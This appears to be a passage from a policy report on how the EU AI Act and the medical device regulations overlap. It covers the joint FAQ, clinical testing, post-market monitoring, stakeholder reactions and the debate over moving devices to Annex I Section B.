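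These requirements overlap, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. The X-ray company might decide beforehand that its program must detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases in the test images. The company chooses this threshold itself, because neither the Act nor the FAQ sets a minimum accuracy for any kind of device. A result of 96% would meet the threshold but would not show that radiologists find more pneumonia with the program than without it. A clinical study could show that and still reveal little about how well the program works on blurred images. The company can plan the accuracy test and the clinical study together and report them in one file.

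If the company needs to study the device in patients (a clinical investigation), the AI Board and the MDCG say that the study counts as real-world testing under the AI Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. A study of the program in a working radiology department fits that definition. The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before sale, but this exclusion does not cover real-world testing, so it would not cover the clinical investigation.

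When the two bodies wrote the FAQ, Article 60 of the Act, which sets detailed rules on real-world testing, covered only Annex III systems and did not change the law on testing medical devices. The Omnibus has extended Article 60 to regulated products. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives medical devices as an example. Under Article 60, the provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Participants must give informed consent, and the test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

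Article 60 still applies "without prejudice" to the rules on testing medical devices, so a clinical investigation has to follow the MDR as before. It is less clear whether the company also needs approval under Article 60. That article requires, among other things, that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. An autonomous surgical robot could hardly meet this condition, because nobody can reverse a cut. If Article 60 applied on top of the MDR, no one could test such a robot on patients. Legislators probably did not intend that, but the FAQ's answer predates the change, so a company planning a study should ask the authorities first.

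### After the sale

Manufacturers already collect data on their devices in use and report serious incidents. The AI Act also requires them to check throughout a high-risk AI system's life that it still meets the Act's requirements for such systems. MDCG 2025-6 describes the main change as the need, where relevant, to look for interactions with other AI systems. For instance, the maker of an X-ray machine might update the AI that sharpens its images. A separate AI program that checks those images for pneumonia would then receive images unlike those in its training data, and could miss more cases although nobody had changed it.

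Hospitals will often notice such problems first. The FAQ says deployers, such as hospitals, must monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer. Under Article 26, if a hospital has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must also tell the authorities and stop using the system.

The FAQ also omits a special rule on reporting serious incidents. Device law already covers reports of deaths and injuries, so under Article 73(10) device makers report to the AI Act authorities only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the company found that its program consistently missed pneumonia in one ethnic group, it might have to report the missed cases under the MDR and the possible discrimination under the AI Act.

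According to the FAQ, the Commission was to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, 11 months before the high-risk rules start for device makers. According to recital 41, this change gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation. Device makers may still build the AI Act's elements into their existing monitoring plan if the result gives equivalent protection.

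### Training and AI literacy

The FAQ's last question is whether manufacturers must define minimum AI training for people such as radiologists and medical physics experts. The answer is not a direct yes or no. Manufacturers must ensure training "when appropriate" as part of risk management, and the device regulations already require them to state any special training users need. The AI Board and the MDCG add that manufacturers should advise on training that helps people interpret the output, but they don't suggest any content, number of hours or test.

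MDCG 2025-6 also cites the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which applies to AI systems of every risk level. When the FAQ was written, providers and deployers had to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Under the amended article, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

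The change makes less difference for hospitals that use high-risk devices. Article 26 still requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could perhaps satisfy Article 4 with a general AI course for all staff, but the radiologist who oversees the pneumonia program would still need to know when that program tends to be wrong.

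## How was the FAQ received, and will devices stay under both laws?

Few organisations seem to have published an opinion of the FAQ itself, but many more have argued over whether medical devices should be under both laws.

### Reactions to the document

Law firms wrote much of the early commentary, most of it neutral summary. King & Spalding's *Navigating the Interplay Between EU AI Act and Medical Device Regulations* (2025), published four days after the FAQ, calls it a "very important reference point" because every member state has a seat on both bodies that issued it, even though it does not bind companies. The firm advises companies on reusing their existing device files for the AI Act, so it has some interest in their taking the FAQ seriously.

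Osborne Clarke's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* (2025) is more reserved. The firm expects the FAQ to become a "go-to resource" for device makers, but says it makes only "some progress" in clarifying the law. It hopes that later guidance and standards will answer the open questions, particularly about research and the period before sale.

OpenRegulatory's only comment on the FAQ in its newsletter was that it "contains some questions and answers". It said it was "not a fan of the EU AI Act" and advised manufacturers to compare their current practice with the new requirements before the deadline. It also mocked the MDCG for writing its guidance on software classification from an "ivory tower".

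The most detailed criticism came from German industry. In BVMed's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2025), a letter to the German economics ministry dated 18 July, several health technology associations complain that the FAQ offers few answers and mostly repeats the two laws without interpreting them. They say that changes to a device, clinical studies and the term "safety component" needed clarification.

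The complaint is fair on at least two of these. The FAQ leaves the meaning of "substantial modification" to future Commission guidelines, and it quotes the definition of a safety component without applying it to devices. The complaint is less fair to the FAQ as a whole, since the classification table gives definite answers and the associations themselves rely on answer 27 for devices that are high-risk under both Annex I and Annex III.

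Informed readers disagreed about what the FAQ means for clinical studies. Osborne Clarke concluded that a manufacturer can study a device in patients under the MDR without first meeting all of the AI Act's requirements. BVMed and the other associations feared that such studies would in practice stop, because using an AI system on patients might count as putting it into service and so trigger those requirements. Osborne Clarke's reading is more plausible, because otherwise a manufacturer would need a certificate before it could collect the evidence for that certificate. Still, the disagreement supports the complaint that the FAQ's answer needed more interpretation.

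Hospitals have to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems. In their letter, the associations also ask whether only doctors qualify, or whether specially trained nurses and technicians could oversee some devices. The FAQ does not answer this.

They also warn that a class I device on the Annex III list might need a notified body under the AI Act while harmonised standards are missing. This should affect very few devices, because the provision they cite, Article 43(1), applies only to biometric systems.

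The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026), by contrast, cited the FAQ in March as a reason not to change the law. It argued that the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine their paperwork, that the FAQ explains how, and that the EU can add more guidance where companies need it. The German associations also wanted more guidance, specific to medical devices, but they wanted changes to the law as well.

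### What moving to "Section B" would mean

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections, and the argument over the double regime is mostly about which section should contain the MDR and IVDR. They are now in Section A, so the Act's high-risk requirements will apply to devices directly. Section B contains the laws on aircraft, cars and trains, among others. A product under Section B can still be high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts it from nearly all of the Act. The provisions that still apply are mainly the classification rule and some that require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the sector's own law.

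In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, which would move both regulations to Section B. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would then update the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of each regulation, "taking into account" the AI Act. The law firm also expects a larger role for common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission can adopt itself.

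Sebastian Fischer of the notified body TÜV SÜD went further, saying that the AI Act's requirements for devices would effectively move into those two annexes, RAPS reports. That is the intended result, but a duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to copy them. The Commission could write the same rules on training data into the MDR or decide that existing device law covers some of them.

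### The case for one route through device law

MedTech Europe, the trade association for European device makers, argues for managing the risks of medical AI under device law because the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. The association writes that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

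This argument has a weakness, because the AI Act does not create a separate pathway for devices, and some of its requirements, such as those on discriminatory bias, are new to device makers. The Act does duplicate a good deal of documentation, and it requires notified bodies to apply for a second designation.

A better argument for a single route is that the two laws do not fit together well. The lawyer Erik Vollebregt called the AI Act part of a "regulatory lasagna" and criticised inconsistencies in key terms, RAPS reported. The FAQ has to explain, for example, that a deployer is not a user. A single law could use one vocabulary. Vollebregt still advised companies to learn how the layers work by reading the Blue Guide. Speakers at a RAPS conference in Barcelona in November 2026 also wanted a simpler system, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

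The cost of new procedures is also harder for small companies to cover, because they have much lower sales than multinationals. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. But the count covers makers of every kind of device, including bandages and wheelchairs, so it does not show how many companies the AI Act would burden.

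The German associations add that the AI Act treats too many low-risk products as high-risk. Under the MDR's Rule 11, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so it becomes high-risk under the AI Act if it contains AI. The associations call this a cascade effect. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status if they pose little risk, and the associations want the same exception for products under Annex I. This would be a smaller change than moving every device to Section B.

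All these groups have a commercial interest, since their members would pay for compliance. BVMed's *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for device law to take precedence over the AI Act and for companies to get another 24 months to prepare. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents the digital industry, also supports the move to Section B.

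### The case for keeping devices under the AI Act

Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, warns in *Medical AI at Risk* that devices in Section B would remain "high-risk" in name but would "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations".

MedTech Europe denies that the move would reduce oversight. The disagreement is partly about timing. The AI Act's requirements would stop applying directly when the move took effect, while any replacements in device law would depend on what the Commission wrote later. Until new rules applied, the maker of the pneumonia program, for example, would have no specific duty under the AI Act to look for discriminatory bias in its data. If the Commission wrote equivalent duties into the MDR in time, MedTech Europe would be largely right.

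In July 2026, CPME (2026) published a joint letter from organisations representing doctors, pharmacists, hospitals, consumers, digital rights groups and standards bodies. The signatories call the proposal an "unacceptable rollback" and ask legislators to keep the MDR and IVDR in Section A. Most of them would gain little commercially from this, although the standards bodies would have more work if companies needed standards for the AI Act.

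Testing organisations have a more obvious stake. The TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which, like TÜV SÜD, are notified bodies. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a September press release timed for a meeting of EU health ministers, warns of a "Sektor-Exit", in which the device reform would take the whole sector out of the AI Act. The association's entry in the lobbying register, TÜV-Verband's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists preserving independent testing and periodic recertification among its aims. Its members earn money from both, which is a reason to check its claims, but doctors and consumer groups, who do not sell inspections, make the same argument about the AI Act.

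The German Medical Association (2026) would prefer to delete the move to Section B. Failing that, it wants legislators to add the AI Act's product requirements for high-risk systems and its Article 26, on the duties of deployers, to the MDR. This would avoid a gap, because the duties would not depend on a later decision by the Commission. Including Article 26 also matters because Annex I of the MDR covers devices and the information supplied with them, so it is not an obvious place for a hospital's duty to assign a competent person to oversee an AI system.

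Stephen Gilbert, who studies the regulation of medical devices, welcomed the move but told Medical Device Network that it was unclear when or whether it would happen. He expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefits arrived.

### The Omnibus deal of May 2026

The European Parliament tried to make the change sooner through the Omnibus, adopting its amendments to that proposal on 26 March 2026. According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, Amendment 44 would have abolished Section A and moved every law in it, including the MDR and IVDR, to Section B. This went well beyond medical devices, because Section A also covers products such as toys and lifts.

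The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. According to MedTech Europe, the Council's position prevailed in the agreement of 7 May. Devices stayed in Section A. Manufacturers got a later start date and a narrower definition of "safety component", but not the single route they had asked for.

Legislators accepted the case against double regulation for machinery, such as industrial robots, but not for medical devices, such as surgical robots. According to the European Parliament's summary of the final text, AI in machinery has to comply only with that sector's own safety rules, which must ensure an equivalent level of health and safety. Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

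### The power to limit duplicated requirements

The main concession to device makers on overlap is the Commission's power under Article 2(13) to limit AI Act requirements that device law already matches. The Commission has to compare the two laws one requirement at a time, so this power is much narrower than moving device law to Section B.

The MDR already has detailed rules on instructions for use, and the Commission might decide that parts of Article 13 of the AI Act add nothing to them. It could make a similar case for parts of the quality system requirements. It would struggle to make that case for the rules on bias in training data or on automatic logs, because device law has no close equivalent. The power is therefore most useful for cutting repeated paperwork, and would probably leave the new substantive duties in place.

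The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet, and it has until August 2027 to do so. It may also be reluctant to finish this work while its proposal to move devices to Section B is pending, since the move would make most of the work unnecessary.

### The revision of the MDR and IVDR

After the May agreement, MedTech Europe called the revision of the MDR and IVDR the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. The law firm Taylor Wessing also expected the revision to become the main forum for the question. The revision, procedure 2025/0404(COD), is still going through Parliament and the Council.

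Parliament's public health committee (SANT) voted on 3 December 2026, according to the TÜV-Verband. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the committee has adopted its position. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

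The committee probably kept the move to Section B, at least in some form. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, and it would have had little reason to do so if the committee had just removed those exemptions. This evidence is indirect, and the committee may have attached conditions, such as a deadline for new AI requirements in the MDR.

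Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before the law changes, whatever a committee votes, and there is no public sign of a settled Council position on this file. In the Omnibus negotiations, the Council insisted on keeping devices in Section A. It could change its mind if the revised MDR contained AI requirements, but the argument about duplication alone did not persuade it in May.

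The timing of the revision matters to manufacturers as much as the outcome. If it takes effect before 2 August 2028, most devices with AI might never have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. If it takes effect later, manufacturers will have to prepare for the AI Act and then perhaps switch to different rules. Those planning now cannot safely assume the move will happen, particularly as work on data takes years. Records of where training images came from and tests on different groups of patients would probably be useful under either regime.

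### Which answers would fall

If devices moved to Section B, much of the FAQ would lose its legal basis. The table assumes that Article 2(2) would apply to devices as it now does to other Section B products, and that the Commission had not yet added AI requirements to device law.

| Questions | What would probably remain | What would fall for high-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: scope and classification | The test for high-risk status and the table of device classes | The conclusion that the device must meet both laws |
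| 5–22: requirements | The descriptions of duties under the MDR and IVDR | The AI Act's duties on data, logs, human oversight and the rest |
| 23–26: clinical evidence and testing | The need for clinical evidence under device law | The AI Act's accuracy requirements |
| 27–28: conformity assessment | The device-law procedure and the sampling of files | The notified body's AI Act checks and its powers over training data |
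| 29–31: changes and older devices | The device rules on significant changes | Substantial modification, predetermined changes and the grace period |
| 32–34: monitoring after sale | Surveillance and incident reports under device law | The AI Act's monitoring plan, including checks on interaction with other AI systems |
| 35–36: in-house devices and training | The conclusion that in-house devices are not high-risk under Article 6(1), and training duties under device law | Probably the AI literacy duty |

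The answers on real-world testing would need rewriting but might not be dropped, because the Omnibus also provides for such testing of products under Section B. If legislators chose the German Medical Association's second option, many of the answers in Part II could stay the same in substance but refer to the MDR instead of the AI Act.

The move would also have an odd effect on devices in the lowest class. Article 2(2) exempts systems from the AI Act only if they are high-risk because of the product they belong to. An ordinary class I device with a chatbot is not high-risk in that way, so the Act would still require it to tell people that they are dealing with AI. On a literal reading, the Act would no longer require this of a class III device with the same chatbot. A class I device that is high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III would still have to meet all the high-risk requirements,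 while a class III implant would be exempt from them.
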